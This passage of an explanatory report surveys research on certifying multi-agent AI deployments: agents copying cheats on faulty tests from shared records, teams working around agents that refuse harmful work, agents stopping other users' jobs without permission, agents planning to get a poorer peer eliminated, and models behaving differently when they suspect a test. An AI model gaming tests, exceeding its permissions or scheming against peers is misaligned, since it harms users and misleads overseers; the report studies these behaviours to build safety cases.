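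An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the shared record, almost always one labelled "rejected". One likely reason is that a rejected cheat still shows other agents a method that works. The reviewer's near-perfect score is therefore accurate, but it would be misleading evidence in a safety case for the whole team. The operator could try keeping rejected work out of the shared record.

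Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each network with one planted cheater. Agents could see the code of six neighbours, with no labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Three rounds after cheating first spread, 30 per cent of agents were cheating, compared with 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rule. Cheating lasted longer within a single conversation, where 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record.

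Results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Mixing models can also bring cheating into a group. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that agents based on small open models spread cheating to stronger commercial ones through code and shared memory. Code review reduced the number of cheats that got through, although separate verifier agents sometimes rejected genuine solutions.

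A safety case for a coding team would need a claim such as "if a cheat enters the shared record, at most ___ per cent of the agents that see it will copy it". To support this claim, the operator could plant cheats in the record and count how many agents copy them, using the same models, instructions and labels as in the real deployment. The operator would also need to estimate how often a first cheat occurs. Vaid's experiments are a poor guide to that rate, because most of them planted the first cheat and every task contained a faulty test. Only some tasks in real projects have faulty tests, so the 94 per cent figure doesn't predict how often a company's agents will cheat.

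### Harm that is nobody's job

Agents can also fail as a group without copying anything bad, because each keeps to its own task. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on ten consulting tasks and two software tasks. On average, the teams did better on business goals but followed ethical guidelines less closely, partly because they worked around refusals. When a single agent refuses to write a harmful proposal, the work stops, but in a team the other agents stopped emailing the ones that refused and carried on. For Claude Opus 4.1, refusals accounted for only about 22 per cent of the gap in ethics scores.

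Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the rest of the explanation. In their main task, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000. They could not do both, so they were forced to choose between safety and money. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445.

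In one experiment, either a single agent wrote software to detect sepsis, or a project-manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that couldn't talk to one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent, so the team's software missed about 16 more of the 28 sepsis patients. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from the model's general ability, or even from the same model's teamwork on another task.

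Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished software, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Averaged across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but only 4 points higher among runs with the same record on those three behaviours. This is good evidence for what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, where people fail to act because they expect someone else to. But the model that read the transcripts knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its judgements even though it had to quote evidence. The explanation also fit the news task less well.

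Asking coders to review one another's work, even specifically for safety problems, didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought most teams close to the single agent's score. With Claude Opus 4.1, consulting teams with an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent.

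The refund agents could easily have this problem, since neither has the job of checking that valid refund claims get paid. The safety case would need to claim that a named agent or person tests the whole arrangement against the safety goal and can change any part of it. The retailer could support this by planting faults that appear only when the agents work together, then checking the logs to see who noticed and what they did. It would still have to measure unpaid refund claims directly, because a safety lead may do everything in the job description and still miss the problem.

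The study divides work much as a real software team does. Its impossible targets are less typical, although companies often ask for safety and savings without saying which comes first. All the models came from Anthropic. The comparison also measures how much worse a team does than a single agent, which may not be safe enough itself.

### One agent for each user

The teams in these studies worked on a shared assignment, but many agents will meet because their users happen to need the same thing. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this situation with five models and 77 scenarios. Agents for different users shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The study compared this arrangement with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone.

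The computing-budget experiment is the closest match to the example of three coding agents with 1, 5 and 6 units. The agents had jobs of varying importance and too little budget to finish them all. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value, while separate agents achieved 30 per cent if they could send messages and 7 per cent if they couldn't. Bigger groups were more passive. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything at all fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen.

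Agents based on GPT and Qwen models had a different fault. They stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher overall, so the fault would look like an improvement in a safety case based only on the total value of the work.

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. Coordinators honoured these requests about twice as often as teams did. The ordering agent had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of runs the message wasn't yet in its context when it placed the order. A software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73 per cent of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46 per cent for trying again. Putting one agent in charge of checkout rescued only 47 per cent, although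 a lead agent had helped with the computing budget. An operator therefore can't cite a remedy's success in one setting as evidence that it will work in another.

For deployments like these, a safety case must claim that a safety-related request reaches the agent that acts on it before that agent acts, which message logs can support. It must also claim that the group does at least as well as a coordinator on the same work, and the operator should test this at the planned group size. Along with the total, the test should report the worst result for any user and every interference with someone else's job.

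The shared calendars and budgets in this study resemble real ones, but the tools were simulated, language models helped write the scenarios, and every scenario involved scarcity. Paliskara and colleagues scored the outcomes mechanically, but they relied on an AI judge to decide whether agents had permission to interfere and didn't check its decisions against human ones. Few certifiers could afford to repeat such tests thousands of times, because one pass through 74 of the scenarios with a team of Opus 5 agents used about 3.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

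Groups sometimes did better than the coordinator. Claude teams of four and eight beat the coordinator on the computing-budget task when a lead agent was told to rank jobs by value. At the clinic, agents for individual patients had to get urgent cases seen in time and rebook the patients they displaced. Three extra instructions, including one not to send urgent patients elsewhere, raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71 to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the coordinator. The coordinator didn't get those instructions, so the result doesn't show that several agents are inherently better than one. More communication didn't always help. Without the extra instructions, Opus 5 teams at the clinic succeeded 81 per cent of the time when the agents couldn't message each other directly and 70 per cent when they could.

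A few sentences of instruction moved the clinic's team from well behind the coordinator to well ahead of it, with the same models and patients. A certificate that named only the models would have covered the team both before and after the change. Chen's experiment tests for the same kind of effect by changing only the rule about who bears the loss when a group fails.

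## Can a deployment rule be tested apart from the agents it governs?

An operator who rewrites a rule and then sees fewer failures can't be sure that the new rule caused the improvement. The supplier may have updated a model in the same week, or the jobs may have been easier. Chen isolates the rule's effect with a controlled experiment. The tester keeps the agents, their goals, the task and the information they can observe the same, changes one rule and the sentence in the prompt that states it, and repeats the trials. Any difference larger than chance must then come from the rule. Chen calls this institutional red-teaming, by analogy with red-teaming a model, which means attacking it to find its weaknesses.

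Chen's main measure is "fatality", the share of agents eliminated (in a real deployment, throttled or shut down) by the end of a game. For every model Chen tested, changing only the consequence rule shifted average fatality by 22 to 58 percentage points. But the safest rule for one model was the most dangerous for others. A tester can therefore isolate a rule's effect on a particular group of agents, but can't declare the rule safe for agents in general.

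### Twelve units and five rules

In each three-round game of the benchmark, IABench-CA, the three agents run on the same model and hold 12 units between them. Chen paired each of the 19 ways to divide 12 whole units among three agents, ignoring order, with every target from 1 to 12, which gives 228 contexts. One of these is the case of the coding agents with 1, 5 and 6 units and a job that needs 10. Seven models each played every context four to six times under each of five rules, for a total of 33,924 games.

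A shortfall after the last round eliminates everyone, so the rules differ only in what happens if the pool is still short after the first or second round. Chen describes them with three coordinates. Concentration is how sharply the expected loss falls on one agent. Identity salience is whether the rule singles out a recognisable agent, such as the one with the fewest units. Incidence is +1 if the loss falls on agents with fewer units, −1 if it falls on agents with more, and 0 if the rule favours neither.

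| Rule | Who leaves after a failed early round | Concentration | Identity salience | Incidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Nobody | Low | Low | 0 |
| Random | One agent, by lottery | Medium | Low | 0 |
| Vote | The agent with the most votes against it | Medium | Weak | Depends on the votes |
| Poorest | The agent with the fewest units left | High | High | +1 |
| Richest | The agent with the most units left | High | High | −1 |

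The poorest and richest rules differ only in incidence, so comparing them isolates its effect. On Chen's scale, the all-or-nothing and random rules differ only in concentration, but they also differ in whether anyone leaves early. Every other pair differs in at least two coordinates. If a group does worse under the poorest rule than under the random one, the tester knows that the rule matters but not which feature is responsible.

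Chen predicted a different failure for each rule. Under all-or-nothing, holding back has no penalty until the end, so each agent may wait for the others to contribute. Under the random rule, contributing gives an agent no protection. A vote gives agents a reason to save their units for bargaining. Under the poorest rule, a generous agent risks becoming the poorest, while the better-off agents may be able to sacrifice the poorest one and still reach the target. Under the richest rule, agents may try to avoid having the most units left instead of trying to reach the target.

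### The same agents under different rules

The table gives average fatality across all 228 contexts for two of the seven models.

| Rule | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 41% | 0% |
| Random | 16% | 21% |
| Vote | 18% | 47% |
| Poorest | 48% | 46% |
| Richest | 9% | 58% |

An operator who had tested only Gemini 3 Pro would choose the richest rule. With Claude Haiku 4.5, that rule would eliminate more than half of the agents. All-or-nothing was the safest rule for every model except Gemini 3 Pro. The richest rule was the least safe for four models, the poorest rule for two, and the vote for one.

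The richest rule, which puts the richest agent at risk, can protect a whole group if that agent has enough units to reach the target alone, because its safest move is then to contribute immediately. Gemini 3 Pro's agents did this, but several other models' agents did not. In the games that GPT-4.1 mini failed under this rule, 55 per cent of the agents' first-round explanations were about not finishing richest.

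Results varied most under voting, with fatality ranging from 8 per cent for GPT-4.1 nano to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1. In GPT-5.1's failed games, the agents contributed only 5 per cent of the target in the first round and kept the rest of their units to bargain with. They then voted out both rich and poor agents, whose units left the game with them.

A rule can affect these fatality figures in two ways, by changing how agents behave and by changing how many are lost after a failed round. Suppose three coding agents have a job that needs 10 units, and all of them contribute nothing in the first round. The poorest rule removes the agent with 1 unit, and the other two still have 11 between them, enough to finish the job. The richest rule removes the agent with 6 units, which leaves the others with only 6, so the whole group is lost. The number of agents lost can therefore differ between the rules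 even when the agents behave identically in the first round. In GPT-4.1 mini's results, the survivors of an elimination could still cover the shortfall in 96 per cent of games under the poorest rule and 33 per cent under the richest.

A certifier counts a lost agent the same way whichever effect caused the loss, but an operator fixing a bad rule needs to know which effect was responsible. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, separated the two effects in a simulated office where an agent could send a restricted file to an outside specialist. Detailed written instructions led to no violations in 384 runs. A software guard that checked each action against the file's original permissions also led to no violations, but the agent tried to break the rule in 51 runs. A tester who counted only violations would rate the two arrangements equally, although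 the second would have failed in 51 runs without the guard.

Chen's most general claim is that the poorest rule was not decisively the safest in any context for any model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because five of the seven models had almost no fatalities under the all-or-nothing rule, so no other rule could do much better. Only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had enough fatalities under that rule for the poorest rule to be decisively safer. Four models also lost fewer agents under the poorest rule than under the richest, so an operator shouldn't simply replace the poorest rule with the richest.

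Chen also reports that under the poorest rule, the poorest agent was out by the end in 30 to 87 per cent of games, depending on the model. Part of this is automatic, since the rule removes the poorest agent after any failed early round, even if the others honestly miscalculated. But some agents planned it. One wrote, "By contributing 0 this round, I ensure A remains the strictly poorest participant". It intended to contribute 12 units by itself in the last round and survive as the sole winner. This was impossible because no agent in that context had more than 10 units, but even a flawed hostile plan can get another agent eliminated.

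The averages also hide large differences between contexts. Every target from 1 to 12 has equal weight, and many groups reach the low ones under any rule. A cluster whose jobs usually need 10 of its 12 units would probably do worse than the average. Chen has little data for any single context, because a model may have played it only four times under each rule. A group that fails half its games would still succeed in all four about one time in sixteen.

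### One sentence about who loses

To find out why agents let the poorest one be eliminated, Chen ran another experiment that changed only the game's description. It used GPT-5.1, which had the highest fatality under the poorest rule. The normal prompt stated that the poorest agent would be eliminated. Chen deleted that sentence from the anonymous version, but the game still eliminated the poorest agent.

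When the game had only one round, the poorest agent was eliminated in 55 of 68 games (81 per cent) with the sentence and 15 of 68 (22 per cent) without it, across 17 contexts with four games each. Average contributions rose from 29 per cent of the target with the sentence to 129 per cent without it. Removing the sentence also made the prompts for the poorest and richest rules identical, and the difference in fatality between the two rules fell from 18 points to zero.

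Over three rounds, much of this protection disappeared. The poorest agent was eliminated in 65 per cent of anonymous games, compared with 87 per cent when the prompt named the target. Chen's explanation is that agents can work out the hidden rule by watching who is eliminated, and that they lose less by waiting when more rounds are to come. Agents inferred the target in 85 of the 131 explanations they wrote after a first elimination, and at least one agent did so in 43 of 44 games.

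How little an agent loses by waiting probably matters more. Chen notes that most of these eliminations happened in the first round, before the agents had observed any, so an operator who kept past eliminations secret shouldn't expect the rate to fall back to 22 per cent. Anonymity also had a drawback under the richest rule, where it raised fatality by 29 points over three rounds, apparently because the richest agent could no longer determine that it needed to pay.

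Chen checked two other explanations. Removing the dramatic language from the prompt made almost no difference, and the poorest agent was still eliminated in 84 per cent of three-round games. Replacing the instruction to survive and become the richest with a cooperative goal had a somewhat larger effect, lowering the rate to 68 per cent.

Chen concludes that identity salience, rather than the payoffs, drives the targeting. The payoffs were the same in both versions, but deleting the sentence that says the poorest will go made the target less prominent and also hid information about those payoffs. An agent that reads the sentence can tell whether it is safe. Without it, the agent has to allow for the possibility that it will go, and a purely calculating agent would then contribute more.

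*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) reports an experiment that fits the second explanation. Agents sharing a fishery voted on bills to remove one of them. Qwen 3.5 122B approved its own bill 85 per cent of the time when the bill named another agent and 3 per cent when it named Qwen itself. Both versions named someone, so the difference came from who would be removed. A tester could distinguish between the two explanations in Chen's game by giving agents a formula that let them work out the target but didn't use the word "poorest". If the targeting returned, information would be the likely cause.

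Under either explanation, operators run the risk that some agents will learn from the wording of a consequence rule that they have nothing to lose if the group fails.

Abdullah X, who cites Chen's work, tested the effect of changing only what agents knew about a rule. Four agents requested shares of 100 units of compute, and software capped each request at 30. Among self-interested agents that needed less than 30, none of 256 requested exactly 30 when the cap was hidden, and 7 did when they could see it. Among agents told to maximise everyone's welfare, the number rose from 2 to 16. Adding a sentence telling agents to request only what they needed brought both numbers to zero. Rule text can thus change behaviour while the mechanism stays the same, but the effect was only 3 to 5 percentage points, compared with 59 in Chen's one-round game.

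### The Institutional Alignment Gap

A high fatality rate could mean that the agents played badly or that the rule made failure hard to avoid. To distinguish these, Chen compares each group of language models with a simulated group that tries to cooperate. The difference is the Institutional Alignment Gap:

gap = fatality of the language-model agents − fatality of the simulated agents

The simulated agents, which Chen calls the reference, follow a plan that is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent would gain by changing only its own choices. If a rule allows several equilibria, the reference uses the one with the most survivors, with ties broken in favour of one without exploitation. At each choice, a simulated agent also has a 10 per cent chance of contributing a random amount instead. A positive gap means that the language models lost more agents than the reference.

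A group can have a negative gap and still be unsafe, because the reference may do badly too. Under the random rule, the reference lost 79 per cent of its agents and GPT-5.1 lost 40 per cent, so GPT-5.1's gap was −38 points after rounding. Under the poorest rule, GPT-4.1 nano lost only 15 per cent, but the reference lost 4 per cent, so GPT-4.1 nano's gap was +11. A certifier who accepted negative gaps and rejected positive ones would approve the group that lost 40 per cent and reject the one that lost 15 per cent.

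The same problem affects another of Chen's arguments about the poorest rule. The gap under that rule is positive for all seven models, which Chen presents as a sign of a universal hazard. But the reference loses only 4 per cent of its agents there, so any group that lost more would have a positive gap.

The gap can also exaggerate the difference between rules. For Gemini 3 Pro, it is +44 under the poorest rule and −16 under the richest, a difference of 60 points, but the agents' fatality differed by only 39 points. The other 21 points come from the reference, which had higher fatality under the richest rule.

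Chen attributes the reference's losses to its random mistakes, but mistakes can't account for the whole 79 per cent. Three agents make at most nine choices in three rounds, and the chance that all nine follow the plan is 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. Even if a single mistake always eliminated the whole group, mistakes would produce a fatality rate of at most 61 per cent. So in some contexts the reference must lose agents even when it follows its plan, which makes it a doubtful standard for safe play under the random rule.

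Chen rightly treats fatality and the other raw outcomes as the primary evidence and the gap as a supplement. The gap may help a researcher ask whether a group could have done better under the same rule, but a certifier should base its failure budgets on the failures themselves.

### Beyond one simple game

Chen kept the game simple so that only one thing would change at a time. The agents can't talk or form coalitions, and elimination is the only way to lose. Real coding agents can usually send messages, and messaging helped the agents that shared a computing budget in the study by Paliskara and colleagues. Communication might help the three agents in Chen's game agree on fair contributions, but it might also help two of them agree to sacrifice the third.

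No one appears to have published a replication of Chen's experiment as of early December 2026. In the closest test with newer models, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (*Cooperation Without Adaptation*, 2026) ran a game with five models. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the pool has fewer than 120 units at the end, they all lose their remaining units with a probability that varies from 0 to 1.

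Four of the five models contributed about 20 units per player, an equal share of the target, whether the chance of loss was 10 per cent or 90 per cent. Chen's models, by contrast, responded strongly to a change in who would bear the consequence. The games and models are too different for a firm conclusion, but a tester shouldn't assume that agents will respond to a harsher penalty just because they respond to one with a named target.

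Four of the models also contributed when there was no risk and contributing could only lose them units. Huynh and colleagues then added an instruction that only the player's own final payoff mattered. At zero risk, the average contribution of Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 18 units to 0.3, and that of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from 19.9 to 1.4. Chen held the agents' goals constant when comparing rules, as the method requires, so the results for the full set of contexts depend on one goal sentence. An operator whose agents have a different goal could find a different rule safest.

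The same study shows why testing one model at a time isn't enough. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target. When a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and the Gemini agents hadn't contributed extra to cover the shortfall. Grok 4.20 contributed far more than its share, and adding one Grok agent to five Qwen agents was enough for the group to reach the target in most games. Each of Chen's seven populations consists of a single model, so an operator who buys agents from two suppliers can't predict the result by averaging two rows of the table.

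Researchers have used similar methods on other kinds of rule, and their results also depend on the setting. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, changed which of ten identical agents could see one another's past actions, without changing the payoffs. The arrangement hardly mattered when the agents' interests were aligned, but it did when agents could free-ride or crowd a shared resource, and the worst arrangement divided them into separate clusters. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), some models began trading private favours only when the manager's job came with a salary, while GPT-4o made no such deals with or without one. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026) reports that how a group is governed strongly affects its performance, but that no structure is always best.

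A change of rules can matter more than a change of model. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, gave groups of agents a puzzle whose clues were spread among them. Small models with a good procedure for pooling the clues were 58 percentage points more accurate than much larger models without one. Han also ran versions that kept a procedure's steps but broke the information it relied on, and credited the procedure only if its advantage then disappeared. Chen's anonymous prompt is a similar control for identity salience, but Chen has no such control for concentration, so it is unclear how much concentration contributes. Han measured accuracy, not safety, and found that a sufficiently capable model could sometimes substitute for the procedure.

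### Keeping the agents the same

The method depends on the agents staying the same while the rule changes, which is difficult when a company rents its models. Chen lists the name used to request each of the seven models, but only the name for Claude Haiku 4.5 includes a version date. Chen ran Gemini 3 Pro through Replicate, an outside hosting service, between January and April 2026. A thread on Google's developer forum, *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, has a deadline of 9 March in its title, which falls during those runs. Replicate may have kept the old version available, but the model's name alone doesn't prove it. If the version changed, games under different rules could still be comparable as long as Chen ran the rules side by side.

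Claude 3.5 Haiku presents a similar problem. Anthropic retired it from its own platforms in February 2026, according to *Model deprecations*, and Chen ran it through Replicate in June and July. Most researchers will soon lose access to other models too. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027 and GPT-5.1, the only model in the naming experiment, on 1 April.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is still available, and Anthropic offers the newer Haiku 5.5. Someone could run the naming experiment on both to see whether the effect appears outside GPT-5.1 and whether it persists after a model update. At Chen's scale, the one-round comparison under the poorest rule would take only 136 short games per model.

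## What are the steps of the certification workflow?

Chen sets out the certification procedure as a short algorithm, which a certifier runs afresh for each deployment:

1. Collect the inputs: each agent's resources, the total the group must reach, the candidate rules, the exact models that will act as agents, and two failure budgets.
2. Measure the context.
3. Estimate each rule's concentration, identity salience and incidence.
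4. Run the simulated cooperative agents under the rule, then the real models.
5. Estimate how often the group fails, how often it needlessly loses a member, how many agents survive, and the Institutional Alignment Gap.
6. Reject the rule if either failure rate is over its budget, or if the long-run risk of drift is too high.
7. Return the remaining rules, with the assumptions behind them, the residual risks and a list of what the operator must monitor.

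Chen doesn't specify how many trials to run, how confident the certifier must be, or who chooses the budgets. All three can change which rules pass, so the certifier has to settle them before the trials begin.

### Setting the budgets

One budget limits the collapse rate, the share of trials in which the whole group fails. The other limits the exploitation rate, the share of trials in which the group loses an agent even though the others hold enough resources to reach the target.

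Suppose the three coding agents handle 200 jobs a month and the operator can tolerate two failed jobs. That gives a collapse budget of 1 per cent. If the agents were patching hospital software, the operator would have to start from the number of patients a failure could harm, and the budget would probably be much smaller.

The exploitation budget is harder to set. Sacrificing the agent with 1 unit may not harm the operator, because the job still gets done, but it harms the customer whose work that agent was doing. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem with driverless cars in the University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. Passengers and other road users bear the risk, while engineers decide whether it is acceptable. They ask developers to document and communicate the basis for that decision. In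 the cluster, the smallest agent's customer should have a say in the exploitation budget.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that regulators, rather than engineers or companies, should set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI after public deliberation. No major jurisdiction has done this yet. Some older industries do have such limits. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the chance of a failure that prevents an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable.

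Developers of the most advanced AI mostly use capability thresholds instead, which don't state how likely harm is. They also choose their own criteria. Under the EU's Code of Practice, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, signatories commit to specify what risk they will accept and to decide on that basis whether to proceed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 0 per cent for consulting the public or regulators about what risk to accept.

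Public limits make sense where a failure can hurt outsiders, but no regulator could set a number for every cluster of coding agents. A regulator could instead limit the harm, and each operator could derive a budget per job from that limit and publish the calculation.

### Measuring the context

Chen summarises the context in three numbers. One is inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents hold the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent in a large group holds everything. For example, if three agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units, the differences between pairs are 4, 5 and 1, which add up to 10. Dividing 10 by the number of agents times their total resources (3 × 12) gives a coefficient of 0.28.

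Group stakes are the target divided by the total resources (10/12, or 0.83). Individual stakes are the target divided by the largest agent's resources (10/6, or 1.67). Individual stakes above 1 mean no agent can reach the target alone.

The certifier also checks whether the group can do without its poorest agent. The table below shows what happens if no agent contributes in the first round and the group then loses one agent.

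| Agent removed | Units left | Can the others still reach 10? |
|---|---|---|
| The one with 1 unit | 11 | Yes |
| The one with 5 units | 7 | No |
| The one with 6 units | 6 | No |

This is enough to flag the poorest rule before any trial, because the two richer agents can sacrifice the poorest agent and still finish the job, and the poorest agent can do nothing to save itself.

A richer agent that contributes early also takes a risk. Suppose the agent with 5 units pays 4.5, the agent with 6 pays 5, and the poorest pays nothing. The pool is half a unit short, and the agents have 0.5, 1 and 1 units left, respectively. The rule removes the agent that started with 5 units, which would have survived the round if it had paid nothing.

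But the sacrifice works only once. If the two remaining agents both contribute nothing again in the second round, the rule removes the one with 5 units, and the last agent can't finish alone. After a first round without contributions, the random rule makes it impossible for the group to succeed two times out of three, and the richest rule always does. The all-or-nothing rule keeps all 12 units available for two more rounds.

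A flag is only a warning, because Chen relies on trials to find out what the actual models do. A rule without a flag may still be unsafe. For example, if the job needed all 12 units, the flag would disappear because the group could no longer spare anyone, but every agent would then have to give everything it has. Chen also flags rules that spread the loss, such as all-or-nothing, when group stakes are intermediate and the models are prone to collapse. Chen gives no range for "intermediate", so it's unclear whether 0.83 counts.

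For three agents, the Gini coefficient, group stakes and individual stakes fully determine how the resources are divided, but for larger groups they don't. For example, with a target of 19, a group with 1, 4, 7 and 8 units and a group with 2, 2, 8 and 8 units both have a Gini coefficient of 0.30, group stakes of 0.95 and individual stakes of 2.38. The first group can reach 19 without its poorest agent, but the second would have only 18 units left. The certifier should therefore check the full list of resources as well as these three numbers.

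### Mapping the rules and running the trials

The certifier can determine the incidence of most rules from their wording, but can determine the vote's incidence only after the trials. The coordinates help show which flags apply, but no later step rejects a rule because of its coordinates.

The Institutional Alignment Gap doesn't affect the decision either. Chen's algorithm estimates it, but none of the grounds for rejection uses it, so a certifier who skipped the simulated agents would certify the same rules. This is reasonable, since the simulated agents do badly under some rules themselves. They may still help an operator whose rule has failed, because if even agents that try to cooperate fail under the rule, the operator should probably change the rule or the resources before trying other models.

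The trials with real models can mislead if the agents recognise that they are in a test. They may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because they think their actions have no consequences. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 per cent of the time.

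*SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, found evidence of the first effect. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of runs in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent of other runs. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the models may have suspected tests mainly in certain kinds of task. But if the same ratio held for the coding agents, a group that suspected a test in every trial and failed 1 per cent of them would fail about 1.6 per cent of its real jobs.

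Certifiers can make trials harder to recognise as tests by building them from real records. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message and had a model write the next reply. A detector labelled at least 98.9 per cent of runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The rate for the rebuilt conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

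The cluster's operator could similarly restore a logged job to the moment before a shortage and let the agents continue under a candidate rule. This is harder than continuing a conversation, because coding agents use files and outside services. The OpenAI team had another model simulate these tools' responses, giving it access to the original code and records of earlier responses. When a detector had to identify the real continuation in a pair of one real and one simulated, it picked the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give.

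Even realistic trials can misestimate how often a system fails. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. After release, the rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the test environment and the live system. With an error of that size, a system that failed 1 per cent of the time in trials would fail 21 per cent of the time in use, so the operator should compare the trial results with the first weeks of real work.

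### How many trials are enough?

The algorithm compares each estimated failure rate with its budget. Read literally, this would let any rule pass after a few trials without a failure. A rule that fails 39 per cent of the time still has about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through six trials without a failure, so Chen's four to six games per rule are far too few to certify a single context. We calculated the sample sizes below ourselves; none comes from Chen's paper.

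*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter test for AI control systems whose inner workings the buyer can't inspect. Like the retailer with its replay log, the researchers calculate how high the true failure rate could plausibly be, and certify the system only if that upper bound is within the limit. When *n* trials produce no failures, the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). A certifier can solve this formula for *n* to find how many failure-free trials a given limit requires.

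| Failure budget | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with at most one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The longer plan is less likely to reject a good rule. A rule that fails once in 1,000 jobs would pass the 299-trial test about 74 per cent of the time and the 473-trial test about 92 per cent. The certifier has to choose the plan in advance, because an operator who could switch to the longer plan after seeing a failure would get a second chance to pass by luck.

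Testing several rules also makes it more likely that one over budget will pass by luck. If five rules are all slightly over budget and each has a 1 in 20 chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 23 per cent. The certifier can correct for this by requiring 99 per cent confidence for each rule. With a 1 per cent budget, each rule then needs 459 trials without a failure, or 2,295 trials for all five. Two budgets require no further correction, because a rule must meet both. The same trials can measure both rates.

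These trial counts are manageable for short games. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) pooled 1,000 trials to certify how reliably an agent chooses the right tool. Running that many trials on realistic jobs with many tool calls would take much more compute.

Finding the single best rule could take even more trials. According to *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), certifying one best option when success rates differ by 5 to 10 percentage points would take hundreds or thousands of runs per option. So it makes sense that Chen's procedure returns every rule that passes without ranking them.

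The formula assumes that the trials are independent. GS and colleagues reset their simulator before each trial. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that this assumption fails for language-model agents because each step they take depends on the steps before it. Treating each whole job as a trial, rather than each step, mostly avoids the problem, as long as the agents start each job with no memory of earlier ones. If the deployed agents will remember earlier jobs, the certifier should treat a sequence of jobs as one trial, which requires much more testing.

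The number of trials needed also depends on how many jobs the system will run after deployment. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, a cluster that runs 200 jobs a month has an 87 per cent chance of at least one collapse each month. To support a claim that the cluster has a 95 per cent chance of getting through a month without a collapse, an operator would need about 11,700 trials with no failures.

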